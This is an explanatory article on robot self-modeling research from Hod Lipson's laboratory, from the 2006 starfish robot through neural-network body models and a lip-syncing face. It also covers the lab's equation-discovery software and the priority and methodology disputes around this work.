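# Hod Lipson's students and collaborators and the spread of robot self-modeling

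## What did the 2006 self-modeling robot do, and what did Bongard and Zykov do next?

Hod Lipson is a mechanical engineer and roboticist who runs the Creative Machines Lab, which has long worked on robots that learn a model of their own body and programs that find equations in data. The lab began at Cornell University and later moved with him to Columbia University. A former doctoral student's CV on the University of Colorado website lists the lab at Cornell as late as 2015.

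Six researchers did most of this work with Lipson. Josh Bongard came to Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher, so he was never Lipson's student. Victor Zykov took his doctorate under Lipson and stayed on as a postdoc, according to *robots from animals to automation*, a podcast page on the robotics news site Robohub. Michael Schmidt was a doctoral student at Cornell, and Robert Kwiatkowski, Boyuan Chen and Yuhang Hu were doctoral students after Lipson moved to Columbia.

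A self-model is a robot's model of its own body, which it learns from its own data and uses to predict the results of its movements. Most robots instead use a model written by an engineer. The maker of a factory arm knows the length of each segment and which way each joint turns, and can use these facts to write equations for the arm's kinematics, the relation between its joint angles and the positions of its parts. The control software uses those equations for as long as the arm lasts.

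Engineers have long been able to tune the numbers in a model like that from measurements, which they call system identification. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modeling as an extension of this practice, in which the robot itself builds and maintains the model. Tuning works well while the body keeps its basic plan, but it helps much less when a segment snaps off or when the software has no description of how the parts connect. The arrangement of the parts and the shape of the body make up the robot's morphology. Animals seem to keep track of their own morphology, and neuroscientists call the result a body schema. Hoffmann et al. (2010) surveyed robotics research under the same name.

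A robot can also do without a model and try things until something works, but this can take too many tries. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from an injury, which is impractical for a planetary rover: "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." Bongard (2006) recounted that early artificial intelligence relied heavily on internal models for planning, and that from about 1991 Rodney Brooks and others argued for robots that act without them. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson returned to models, but required the robot to create its own.

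### Sixteen movements, a quarter of a million simulations

The three described their robot in *Science* in November 2006. It looked something like a starfish, with four legs and eight motorized joints. It had no camera. A sensor on each joint confirmed that it had reached the commanded angle. The robot's only evidence about its own shape came from two tilt sensors, which measured how its main body leaned.

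The robot starts by making a random movement and recording the resulting tilt. Software then searches for bodies that would have tilted the same way, and keeps 15 candidates. Each candidate is a small physics simulation of a main body and eight limbs. A limb may attach to the body or to another limb, and several may branch from the same one. The search changes the candidates at random and keeps the changes that bring the simulated tilt closer to the recorded tilt.

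Many different bodies could explain the tilt measured after a single movement, so the software searches for a next movement for which the 15 candidate models predict the most widely differing tilts. The robot performs that movement, and the software fits the models again using the new reading along with the earlier ones.

In an invented example far simpler than the real robot, only two models remain. Model A has a certain piece hanging from the end of the front leg, and model B has it hanging from the back of the main body. The first random movement tilted the robot 5 degrees to the left, which both models reproduce. The software then simulates other movements with both models. For one movement, model A predicts a tilt of 4 degrees and model B a tilt of 6, a difference that a slightly noisy sensor could easily obscure. For another, model A predicts 12 degrees to the left and model B predicts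 3 degrees to the right. The robot performs this second movement and measures a tilt of 11 degrees to the left. Model A was off by 1 degree and model B by 14, so the software discards B and works on variants of A in the next round of fitting.

This is the estimation-exploration loop, which Bongard and Lipson had described a year earlier in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (2005) as a general method for working out the structure of a hidden system with as few experiments as possible. Their version evolves a population of candidate models alongside a population of informative tests. Choosing the test on which rival models disagree most was already known in machine learning as "query by committee". The hidden system need not be a robot, and the laboratory later used the loop to look for equations.

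The *Science* robot went through the loop 16 times, while the software ran about 262,000 simulated trials, or roughly 16,000 for every physical movement. The method relies on simulation because simulated trials are easy to run and don't risk a damaging fall.

After the last cycle, the software uses the most accurate model to search for a gait, a sequence of movements that carries the simulated body forward. The robot then walks with that gait. If its sensors later detect something the model did not predict, the loop restarts from the current best model.

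### How well it worked

To test whether the choice of movements mattered, the team compared the method with two baselines that moved at random. The first made all 16 random movements and then fitted models to the whole batch. The second alternated between single random movements and rounds of fitting. All three used the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing, and the team ran each one 30 times before damage and 30 times after.

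| | Random movements, then fitting | Random movements alternating with fitting | Movements chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

People tend to remember the first row, but it is the weakest evidence of the three. With only thirty runs, equally good methods would show a gap as wide as 13 against 7 about one time in ten, and as wide as 13 against 8 about one time in six, by a standard two-proportion test. The differences in the other two rows are much too large, given the spread between runs, to put down to luck. The second baseline barely improved on the first, so alternating movement and fitting brought little by itself, and the gain came from choosing the movements.

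Even so, the loop settled on the wrong body in 17 of its 30 runs. The robot could not identify those runs without already knowing its own shape, so the team judged each run by how much its final models disagreed. Disagreement tended to be larger when the models were less accurate, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.425. The team chose the run with the least disagreement and used its best model for walking.

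Choosing the best of 30 runs this way is fair because it uses only information the robot has, but the robot has to make 16 movements for each run, or 480 in total. The team estimated that recovery by physical trial and error would take hundreds or thousands of tests, so the saving when the robot first discovers its body is smaller than "16 movements" suggests.

The software used the chosen model to design 30 gaits, and the robot performed all of them, along with 30 random sequences for comparison. The designed gaits clearly tended to move the robot forward, unlike the random sequences. The distances it traveled differed somewhat from the predictions, probably because of friction and because small errors matter a lot when the robot passes through a symmetrical posture.

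Then the team removed the lower part of one leg. The loop resumed from the best model and estimated the length of what remained, 9.7 cm, with a mean error of 2.17 cm. That is a little over a fifth of the true length, compared with roughly half for the random baselines. The estimates also varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm against about 3 cm for the baselines. Here 16 movements were enough to produce a useful estimate. The software used the revised model to design a new gait, and the robot limped forward.

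The team had made this second problem easier, however, by keeping the layout the loop had found before the damage and allowing only the limb sizes to change. So the robot found out which part had shrunk and by how much, rather than rediscovering its whole body plan.

The team also helped the robot in the first stage by supplying a physics simulator with gravity and ground contact built in, and by limiting the search to layouts that lie flat in a plane. They preferred explicit simulations to neural networks partly so that a person could look at a model and see whether it was right, and partly because a network that had learned only to predict tilt could not score a gait by the distance it covered. Kwiatkowski, Chen and Hu later used a neural network as the self-model.

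The work was well received. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, who was not involved in it, told Peter Weiss of *Science News* that it offered "a new way toward solving this important problem." The Engineer's *the conscious robot* described the machine as "the first robot capable of detecting its own shape" and of using that knowledge to adapt efficiently to damage.

### Was it the first?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, disputed the robot's priority in *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (2007), a letter to *Science* that May. He gives a longer account on his web page, which is reproduced in the blog post *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf* (2022). He says that Alexander Gloye and his team in Berlin built the first resilient self-modeling machines in 2004, that the Cornell article was "possibly the second publication" of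 its kind, and that its reviewers had missed the earlier one. A profile of IDSIA's robotics lab on the trade site Expo21XX contains nearly the same passage, so it hardly counts as independent support. Schmidhuber also had a stake in the dispute, since Gloye had joined IDSIA by then and Schmidhuber's page presents the Berlin work as being in the spirit of a 1990 paper of his own.

The Berlin machines were the FU-Fighters, wheeled soccer robots from the Freie Universität, and their self-model compensated for a delay in the control system. A central computer steered the robots using images from a camera above the field, but by the time a command arrived, the image it was based on was about a tenth of a second old. Behnke, Egorova and colleagues put the resulting position error at up to 20 cm for a robot moving at 2 meters per second, and trained a neural network to predict the robot's actual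 position.

Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues (2005) took this further in *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Their predictor received 42 numbers, seven for each of the last six video frames, describing the robot's recent positions, orientations and commands. It used them to forecast the robot's position and orientation one or four frames ahead. The group replaced the hand-written physics in their simulator with the trained predictor, so that after a mechanical change they could retrain it on new data instead of rewriting equations.

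The damage test appears in a separate 2005 article by Gloye and three colleagues, not in that paper. Schmidhuber's page quotes the article at length. They disconnected one of a robot's four motors, let the camera track the robot while the computer relearned how the robot responded to commands, and then corrected the commands accordingly. "The robot is somewhat slower, but it can drive accurately again," they wrote. The recovery took a few seconds.

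So Schmidhuber has a good case on damage. Before the Cornell robot, there was already a robot whose control system learned a model of its own motion from data and used it to recover from a broken part. Other researchers were also exploring the general idea of a robot learning to predict the effects of its own commands. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022), a later paper from Lipson's laboratory, cites a 2005 conference paper by Dearden and Demiris called *Learning forward models for robots*.

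The Cornell team claimed less in the body of their article than its title or the press coverage did. They said they were the first to demonstrate a physical system that could recover its own topology, meaning which part attaches to which, with little prior knowledge, and then adjust the resulting model after an unexpected change. The Berlin predictor connects commands to motion and doesn't represent the robot's parts, not even its wheels. The Berlin robots also had a spare wheel, since three are enough to drive in any direction, and their method didn't choose movements for the information they would yield. The Cornell claim about topology therefore still holds. But the part of their experiment that drew the most attention was recovery from injury, where the layout stayed fixed and the Berlin group had been earlier.

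### Bongard at Vermont

Bongard had already left Cornell when the article appeared. The podcast Talking Robots introduced him as an assistant professor at the University of Vermont in its interview that December, *Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson* (2006).

Bongard kept working on self-modeling there for a few years, mostly by applying the method to new targets. In Bongard (2007), a robot built a physical model of its surroundings in the way the Cornell robot had built one of its body. Because the model obeyed physics, a slow-moving robot could use it to extrapolate and predict the much higher top speed at which it could safely cross a piece of terrain. Bongard (2009) extended the algorithm from one robot to several. In that paper, he criticized rival approaches for adapting too slowly or needing a person to supply a starting behavior or a hand-made simulation.

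Bongard then turned from how robots discover their bodies to which bodies are worth having. Bongard (2011) evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to move toward a light. In the early phases, each robot changed shape during its trial and became upright only partway through; by the last phase, it was upright from the start. Evolution produced upright light-seekers sooner this way than in four comparison versions with less bodily change or none, and their behavior was more robust. The changes of shape were part of the experimental design, and the robots did not model themselves. Bongard and Lipson remained collaborators, and Bongard and Lipson (2014) appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* with one address in Vermont and the other at Cornell.

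The best-known result of this second phase is the xenobot, a small living machine made of frog cells, whose shape an evolutionary algorithm first designs in simulation. Sam Kriegman, then Bongard's doctoral student, was the first author of the 2020 paper on these "reconfigurable organisms", and Bongard was a co-author. The simulations used Voxelyze, a physics engine for soft bodies that Jonathan Hiller wrote with Lipson at Cornell. This links the work directly to Lipson, though the link has little to do with self-models. Kriegman's thesis also lists a 2019 paper on damaged robots that recover function by changing shape, whereas the 2006 Cornell robot kept its damaged body and changed its gait.

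Bongard is still at Vermont. The publication list *Josh C. Bongard* includes at least 168 of his papers up to 2025. Two of the 2025 papers are about steering simulated cells with written prompts, and one is about the evolution of equations, which is close to the other half of Lipson's program.

### Zykov and the cubes

At Cornell, Zykov mainly studied machines that copy and repair themselves, and the starfish robot was something of a side project. In 2005 he, Lipson and two colleagues reported in *Nature* on a small tower of motorized cubes that could assemble a second tower like itself, as long as people kept supplying it with cubes. The copying relied on ready-made modules and did not require the machine to learn anything about its own shape.

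Zykov then developed the cubes into Molecubes, which were cheap to make and simple enough for beginners, with instructions online. According to Robohub, the German automation company Festo adopted them as educational robots and was interested in using modular machines to create factories that could rearrange themselves. The same undated page says Zykov left Cornell for California, as On-Deck Systems Head at the Kite Assist Institute.

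## How did Kwiatkowski, Chen and Hu make the self-model a neural network?

At Columbia, Lipson's students replaced the 2006 robot's simulations with a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers a training program changes until the outputs match recorded examples. Engineers no longer have to write a physics simulator, but the network needs far more data than the 2006 robot's 16 movements, and it can predict only the kinds of things in its examples.

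### A thousand random trajectories

Robert Kwiatkowski, then a doctoral student in computer science, worked with a WidowX, an off-the-shelf arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that the arm moved at random and collected about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. Kwiatkowski and Lipson used these to train a network that predicts the position of the end effector, the working tip of the arm. After less than 35 hours of training, the predictions came within about 4 cm of the real arm.

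The movements served only to produce data, so the model is task-agnostic, meaning the same network can serve any task that depends on where the tip goes. The arm used the model to pick up small balls and drop them into a container. Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn* reports that the arm then wrote "hi" with a marker, without further training.

The arm completed the pick-and-place task every time with feedback and 44 percent of the time without it. Errors add up when the arm gets no feedback. If a reach takes five steps and the model misjudges each one by 1 cm in the same direction, an arm that relies on the model throughout ends up 5 cm from the ball and misses it. An arm that corrects its position after every step starts each new prediction from the right place, so it ends up only 1 cm off. Kwiatkowski compared working without feedback to picking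 up a glass of water with your eyes closed. The 44 percent is the better measure of the self-model alone, because even a rough model is good enough if feedback keeps correcting the arm.

For the damage test, the researchers swapped one part of the arm for a 3D-printed piece that made the arm longer and changed the angle of the gripper. The robot detected the mismatch, collected new data by moving at random, and retrained the network. According to Evarts, the arm then resumed its pick-and-place work with little loss of performance. All four joints still worked, so the damage was milder than the 2006 robot's loss of half a leg.

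The model's main limit was that it covered only the arm's tip. An arm reaching across a crowded table can put its gripper in the right place and still knock over a lamp with its elbow, and the network would not predict that collision.

Kwiatkowski kept working on self-models through his Columbia thesis, *Deep Self-Modeling for Robotic Systems* (2022). That year he, Hu, Chen and Lipson also tried to measure when a self-model is worth using. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, they compared learning through a self-model with learning a task directly. They found that the self-model's advantage grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move, which accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in that advantage. By that measure, a four-joint arm should gain relatively little from a self-model, yet the laboratory's next two main systems were also four-joint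 arms.

### A model of the whole body

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues extended the self-model from the robot's tip to its whole body. Their network takes any point in space and a set of joint angles, and returns the distance from that point to the surface of the robot's body. *Science Robotics* published the work in July 2022.

The number is a signed distance: positive outside the body, zero on its surface and negative inside. Its sign therefore settles whether the robot would fill that point, which is why the team describes the exchange as an occupancy query. The formula is

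signed distance = F(C(X), K(A))

where X holds the three coordinates of the point and A holds the joint angles. C and K are small networks that process the point and the angles separately, and F is a third network that combines their results.

In an invented example, the arm stands upright and the query point lies 10 cm to the right of its forearm, so the network should return about 10 cm. If the point stays the same and the real arm stays still, but the elbow angle in the query changes to bend the arm to the right, the output shrinks. It reaches zero when the forearm would touch the point and turns negative when the forearm would cover it.

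The network learned such distances without anyone measuring them. Five depth cameras, four at the sides and one overhead, recorded the arm moving at random, and software merged their images into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. Training then pushed the network to meet a few conditions. Its output should be zero at points in the cloud and increase fastest straight out from the surface. At other points, the output should not be near zero. It should also change by one centimeter for each centimeter of movement directly toward or away from the body, as a true distance does.

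The team collected 7,888 real scans at about 8 seconds each, which took roughly 17 hours. Training took about another day on a single graphics processor. The trained model takes up 1.1 MB and is accurate to about one percent of the arm's workspace. It needs only joint angles as input, with no camera.

To make the arm reach for a ball, the software runs the query backward, searching for joint angles that bring the body close to points on the ball's surface. It starts from thousands of sets of joint angles. For each set, the network gives the distances from those points to the body, and the software adjusts the angles to reduce the total. It can tell which way to adjust them because the network is differentiable, meaning that calculus gives the effect of a small change in any joint angle on the output. The search took about 3 seconds.

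This method lets any part of the arm touch the ball, because a signed distance doesn't distinguish the gripper from the elbow. To reach with the tip, the team kept network K, already trained on thousands of joint angles, and added two layers that output the tip's position. The error was about 0.5 cm. An identical network trained from scratch to predict only the tip, much as Kwiatkowski's had been, was off by 1.3 cm and did far worse in the reaching task. Learning the whole body therefore also produced a better model of the tip, the only part the 2019 system had covered.

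To check for collisions, the software runs the same query on an obstacle. It adds up the distances from points on the obstacle's surface to the body, and counts a pose as a collision if the total is at or below a small threshold. This is a crude test, because an arm that touches one corner of a block can still be far from the other corners, and those distances can push the total above the threshold.

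Chen and colleagues combined this check with a standard planner that builds a path out of many small movements. In 100 simulated tasks with a 20 cm block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted would be clear. The simulated arm avoided the block on 92 of them. That is 97 percent of the paths, or 92 percent of the tasks if the five without a path count as failures. The team demonstrated the same tasks on the real arm, but the success rates come from simulation.

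In one damage test on the real arm, the team disconnected the second-to-last motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the tip. Both times, the new scan of the arm no longer matched the model's prediction. The software then searched for the joint angles that best explained the scan. With the motor disconnected, it kept finding about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command had been, which suggested a broken motor. With the stick attached, the angles it found agreed with the commands, so the shape of the arm must have changed. The diagnosis was easier because the team allowed only those two kinds of fault, and never both at once. With 50 new examples and about 8 minutes of further training, the model matched the arm again.

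One of the 2006 team's objections to neural networks was that a person can't look at one and see whether it is right. People can check Chen's model by eye, because software can query it at many points and draw the body it describes in about 2.4 seconds. But the model doesn't include weight, friction or ground contact, so it could not have been used to design a gait, as the 2006 simulations were. Chen and colleagues also left out the earlier robot's ability to choose informative movements, which had given that robot its advantage. They list adding this ability as a possible improvement that could let the robot learn from less data.

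Chen completed his doctorate under Lipson in 2022. His thesis treated a robot's model of its own body as one of three kinds of model it needs, along with models of other agents and of the physical environment. By that July, an article on the Columbia Engineering website described him as a roboticist at Duke University. "The idea is that robots need to take care of themselves," he said, but the self-modeling setup used five calibrated cameras around a table, which is a lot of equipment for a robot meant to do that.

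### One camera instead of five

Yuhang Hu reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) describes a model that learns a robot's three-dimensional body from two-dimensional images. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2025.

The arm moves through many poses while the camera takes a 100-by-100-pixel picture of each. Software turns each picture into a silhouette, white where the arm is and black elsewhere. The network receives no depth measurements, so it has to infer a body shape that would produce the right silhouette in each pose.

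For each pixel, the software follows a straight line from the camera into the scene and queries 64 points along it. The network returns two numbers for each point: a density σ, which shows how strongly it predicts that the arm fills the point, and a visibility α, which shows whether the camera could see it. The predicted brightness of the pixel is

pixel = σ₁α₁ + σ₂α₂ + … + σ₆₄α₆₄

The training program compares this predicted image with the real silhouette and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The technique adapts neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a scene from photographs taken from several angles.

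A fixed camera captures only one side of the arm, so the team used the arm's motion to show the other sides. Turning the base 30 degrees gives the camera the same view as circling it 30 degrees the other way around a motionless arm. The second joint, which tilts the arm, provides more views in the same way. The software applies both rotations by formula before passing each point to the network, which learns the effects of the remaining two joints.

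This is clever, but it means that the engineers supplied half of the joint motions. The abstract therefore overstates the method when it says that it removes the need for "kinematic priors", which are facts about how the joints move that someone gives the robot in advance. The team also used 12,000 images, 10,000 for training and validation and 2,000 for testing, which is more than Chen's 7,888 scans, although the same sentence of the abstract says that the method avoids extensive data collection and Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* mentions "a short video clip". The method does need fewer cameras and less calibration. The model is also smaller, at 333 KB against 1.1 MB, though both are tiny for current hardware.

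Most of each picture is background, so a network can get a fairly low error by predicting an entirely black image, and early versions got stuck doing this during training. Hu and colleagues restarted any run that produced only black images, and for the first 200 rounds they trained on the central part of the picture, where the arm takes up more space.

They tested the method on two arms whose third motors turned in different directions. On the 2,000 test images, the network had a lower error than a baseline that picked the training image with the most similar joint angles. In demonstrations, the second arm also followed a spiral with its tip and moved around obstacles. The measured results compare only flat images because the team had no separate way to measure the real arm's three-dimensional shape, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

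For the damage test, the team gave the second arm a bent link. The old model's predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images, but they matched again after retraining. The team retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new images to see how recovery depended on the amount of data. The test shows that the model can learn a bent shape, but it is weaker evidence of recovery than Kwiatkowski's test, in which the altered arm resumed its task.

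Hu described a car factory where an arm knocked out of alignment could "watch itself, tweak its movements, and get back to welding." The experiment took place in much more controlled conditions than a factory's. The team painted the arms black and blue, put a plain background behind them and aimed the camera at the point where the first two joint axes meet.

### More joints, and a camera on the robot

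Schulze and Lipson (2023), in *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning*, modeled an arm with seven joints, also without depth images. More joints make learning harder because the position of each segment depends on all the joints before it. Schulze and Lipson therefore included images in which only one joint had moved, then images with two, and so on up to all seven. They also gave each joint its own small network, which helped the model retain what it had learned about that joint.

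The average error was 2.4 cm, just under 2 percent of the workspace's shortest dimension. The model was less accurate on fine detail, and the predicted and true volumes overlapped by only 57 percent on the team's measure. The team also improved the collision check by having the software look for the single point in the obstacle that the robot is most likely to fill, instead of adding up values over the whole obstacle. Touching one corner is therefore enough to reject a pose. All of this work was done in simulation.

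In a 2025 article in *npj Robotics*, Hu, Chen and Lipson instead put a single first-person camera on a robot with 12 degrees of freedom. Its model predicts how the robot will move rather than the shape of its body, which restores an ability that Chen's geometric model lacked. The robot used the model for basic locomotion, and it detected damaged components and adapted to them. The team also tested the method on robots with other layouts. This robot is closer to the 2006 robot than any of the arms are, because it has to move around and no outside camera films its body.

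### Does a robot face have a self-model?

The laboratory has worked on robotic faces since at least 2021, when Chen, Hu, Lipson and two colleagues presented *Smile Like You Mean It*, about a face that runs on learned models. *Science Robotics* published the team's work on a newer face in January 2026. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), the team put this face, which has 26 motors, in front of a mirror, where it made thousands of random expressions and learned how its motors changed its appearance. It then learned lip motion from hours of YouTube videos.

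The article itself, *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat different account. A camera does the job of a mirror by recording the robot's random movements. The lips and jaw have ten degrees of freedom. For examples of speech, the team used Wav2Lip, an existing program that alters a video so that a face appears to speak a given recording. They applied it to footage of the robot to produce synthetic videos of how the robot should look while talking.

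One network compresses every video frame into 16 numbers. For each synthetic frame, the software finds the real frame with the closest numbers and takes the motor command that produced that real frame. Choosing frames one at a time would make the lips jitter, so a second network learns to generate smooth sequences from the most recent commands and the next frames of the target video.

The team asked 1,300 people which of three robot performances best matched a synthetic target video. They chose the new method 62 percent of the time, a simple rule that opens the jaw wider for louder sound 23 percent, and a method that matches the outline of the lips 14 percent. The team's numerical error score rated the jaw rule clearly worse than the lip-outline method, so the score doesn't match human judgment very closely. Yet the claim that the robot can lip-sync in ten languages absent from its training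 rests on the same kind of score and one test sentence per language. Lipson also acknowledged that the robot had trouble with "B" and "W".

Hu and colleagues call the model of the face a "learned self-model" and cite the robots of 2006, 2022 and 2025 as its predecessors. The first stage of learning fits that description well, because the robot moves at random, records what happens to its own body and learns the connection between the two. A self-model in the usual sense predicts what a command will do, but this robot mostly uses the connection in reverse, to find the command that will produce a desired appearance. Chen's arm also worked backward from a target to joint angles, but by searching a model that predicted forward. The second stage isn't self-modeling, because the face learns what lips should do during human speech.

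The mirror doesn't test whether Hu's face can recognize itself, because every frame in its training data already shows its own face. *Building a robotic self* describes robots that do have to recognize themselves. They learn to predict what they will see after each of their own movements, then use the prediction error to judge whether a moving figure in a mirror is their own reflection.

Hu led the lip study for his doctorate. The article gives his present address as AheadForm, Inc., in New York, and lists Chen, still at Duke, among the colleagues who helped with the software.

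## How did the laboratory's search methods become software that finds equations?

In their 2006 paper, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson suggested that the robot's way of generating and testing hypotheses about its body could help in other fields, such as the study of biological networks or damaged structures, and could even automate parts of science.

Bongard and Lipson followed this up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2007 with software that looked for differential equations, which give the rate at which something changes. For example, a differential equation might give the growth rate of a rabbit population from the current numbers of rabbits and foxes. The software used rival models and informative tests, as in the estimation-exploration loop, but each model was now a set of equations, so nobody had to write a physics simulator first.

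According to the Creative Machines Lab's page on the project, the software was also new in modeling each variable separately, disturbing the system to bring out behavior that is otherwise hard to observe, and simplifying the equations as it went. Separate modeling makes the search easier because the software can use the recorded number of foxes while it works on the rabbit equation, so a bad fox equation can't spoil a good rabbit equation. Bongard and Lipson tried the method on four simulated systems and two real ones, from mechanics, ecology and systems biology. The method needed measurements of every variable.

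### How a formula evolves

Lipson and Michael Schmidt, then a doctoral student in computational biology, next looked for physical laws in recordings of swinging and sliding objects (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009, *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*). They used symbolic regression, which searches for both the form of a formula and the constants that fit the data. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants, such as the slope and height of a straight line.

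A computer can store a formula as a tree. For ω² − 19.6 cos θ, the top of the tree is a minus sign. One branch multiplies ω by itself, and the other multiplies 19.6 by the cosine of θ. The search starts with random trees. A mutation changes one piece of a tree, such as turning a plus sign into a times sign, and a crossover joins part of one formula to part of another. The software keeps only the formulas that do better.

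Schmidt and Lipson's *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) describes a search with a population of 2,048 formulas, spread over 32 processor cores. Each formula could have up to 128 operations and could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, and cosines. That allows roughly 10¹⁰⁸ formulas, not counting the possible constants, which is far too many to try one by one.

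The supplement also traces one successful search, for the equation of an ellipse. The first random formula was x + x − c − y, where c is a constant. It scored −1.42 on a scale where 0 is perfect. A mutation later produced the first squared term, and a crossover raised the score from −0.30 to −0.07. The search then reached (x + y − x)·y + c·x·x, a clumsy form of the right answer, and one more mutation simplified it to y² + c·x². The final score was −0.005.

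Scoring thousands of formulas on all the data is slow, so the software used a sample of 128 data points at a time and evolved the choice of sample too. Schmidt's 2011 thesis, *Machine Science*, explains that a few well-chosen points are enough to tell candidate models apart. This resembles the 2006 robot's choice of movements, except that the software chose among measurements it already had instead of running new experiments on the pendulums.

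A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, if only by fitting the noise. So the software returned about ten formulas, each the most accurate it had found of that length, and a person picked one. Accuracy tended to jump at a certain length and then barely improve. In all of Schmidt and Lipson's experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact physical law.

### Why a constant value is not enough

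Many physical laws describe conserved quantities, which stay constant while other quantities change. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum is one example. To discover such a law, the software has to do more than find a formula whose value stays constant over the data, because some formulas are constant whatever the data are. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle.

In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (2010), Schmidt and Lipson describe how hard it was to exclude formulas that fit the data without describing it. When they rewarded formulas that equaled zero on the data, the search returned x − x. They added a check to reject formulas that simplified to zero, but the search found identities too complicated for it to catch. Rewarding formulas for being nonzero away from the data produced ones like 1/(1 + x²), which can get very close to zero without describing anything.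 In 20 one-hour trials, these direct methods never found the equation of a circle.

What worked was to compare rates of change. If a formula f of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω really is constant as the pendulum swings, any effect of a change in θ must cancel the effect of the accompanying change in ω. The formula therefore predicts a ratio:

Δω/Δθ = −(∂f/∂θ) / (∂f/∂ω)

Here ∂f/∂θ is how quickly f changes when only θ changes, and ∂f/∂ω is the same for ω. The software can also calculate Δω/Δθ from the recording by dividing the velocity's rate of change by the angle's rate of change.

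Take a pendulum one meter long that is 30 degrees from vertical and swinging outward at 2 radians per second (the numbers are invented). Gravity slows it by 4.9 radians per second every second, so the measured ratio is −4.9/2, or −2.45. Four candidate formulas give these predictions:

| Candidate formula | Predicted ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ω² − 19.6 cos θ | −2.45 | Matches |
| ω² − 10 cos θ | −1.25 | Wrong constant |
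| sin²θ + cos²θ | 0 divided by 0 | No prediction |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ² + ω²) | −0.26 | Nearly constant, but wrong |

The last formula would do well in a test of constancy because its value stays close to 4.57. The ratio reveals its flaw, however small its changes are, because dividing one rate by the other cancels the formula's overall scale. The first formula is the energy law, apart from a constant factor, and is the one the software found for the single pendulum.

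To score a candidate, the software makes this comparison at every data point and averages the results:

score = −(1/N) Σ log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|)

N is the number of points, and the logarithm keeps a few huge ratios from outweighing the rest. With this score, the search found the circle in under a minute in each of 20 trials.

Schmidt and Lipson sometimes changed or ignored the sign of the ratio, which let the search also find Lagrangians. A Lagrangian is a system's energy of motion minus its potential energy. It sums up how the system moves, but its value doesn't stay constant.

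### Thirty hours for the double pendulum

A double pendulum has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, and at high energy its motion is chaotic. Cameras tracked markers on a real one, and Schmidt and Lipson gave the software the angles and angular velocities of both arms.

The result depended on which recordings the researchers used. With recordings of only fast, chaotic motion, the search found conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when gravity matters little. Slow swings alone led to approximations that hold only for small angles. With both kinds of motion, the search found the exact form of the energy law. The researchers had to notice for themselves that the data were too narrow.

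The search took 30 hours on 32 cores, compared with a few minutes for a single sliding mass on springs. When Schmidt and Lipson started it with terms from the laws of simpler systems, the time fell from 30–40 hours to 7–8 hours. This is a reduction by a factor of about four to six, though they call it nearly an order of magnitude. The saving is still large and suggests that a program can build on laws it has already found.

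The search gave the law's constants only as numbers, so Schmidt and Lipson fitted the same formula to 100 simulated double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths. A second search then found how each constant depended on those masses and lengths, taking less than 30 seconds per constant.

### How much physics did the method assume?

According to the paper's abstract, the software found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry." Christopher Hillar, a mathematician, and Friedrich Sommer, a theoretical neuroscientist, disagreed in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009). They also sent *Science* a technical comment, which the journal rejected. They later set out their full argument in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012).

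Their first objection is that the published score can't work for systems with more than two variables. In such a system, the supplement's formula for the predicted ratio of two variables x and y is

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

where dx/dy and dy/dx come from the measurements. Multiplying the bottom line by dx/dy gives exactly the top line, so the whole expression equals dx/dy whatever f is. The "prediction" is just the measurement again, and every formula gets a perfect score. The supplement works through this calculation for the double pendulum's energy law and presents the match as confirmation, but a nonsense formula would have matched too.

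The algebra is right. But a score like that couldn't have guided a search, so the software that found the double pendulum's law must have used something else. Hillar and Sommer think it used the simpler ratio from the two-variable case. They also object that this ratio has physics built into it. When x is a position and y is its velocity, the test with one choice of sign follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe how energy governs motion. With the other sign, it amounts to Newton's second law in special cases.

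This second objection is weaker for the single pendulum. With only two variables, the ratio test amounts to requiring the formula to stay constant over time. This assumes that something is conserved, but not what that quantity is. The double pendulum has four variables, and a conserved quantity only has to stay constant overall, so a test that requires one position and its velocity to balance by themselves adds an assumption from mechanics.

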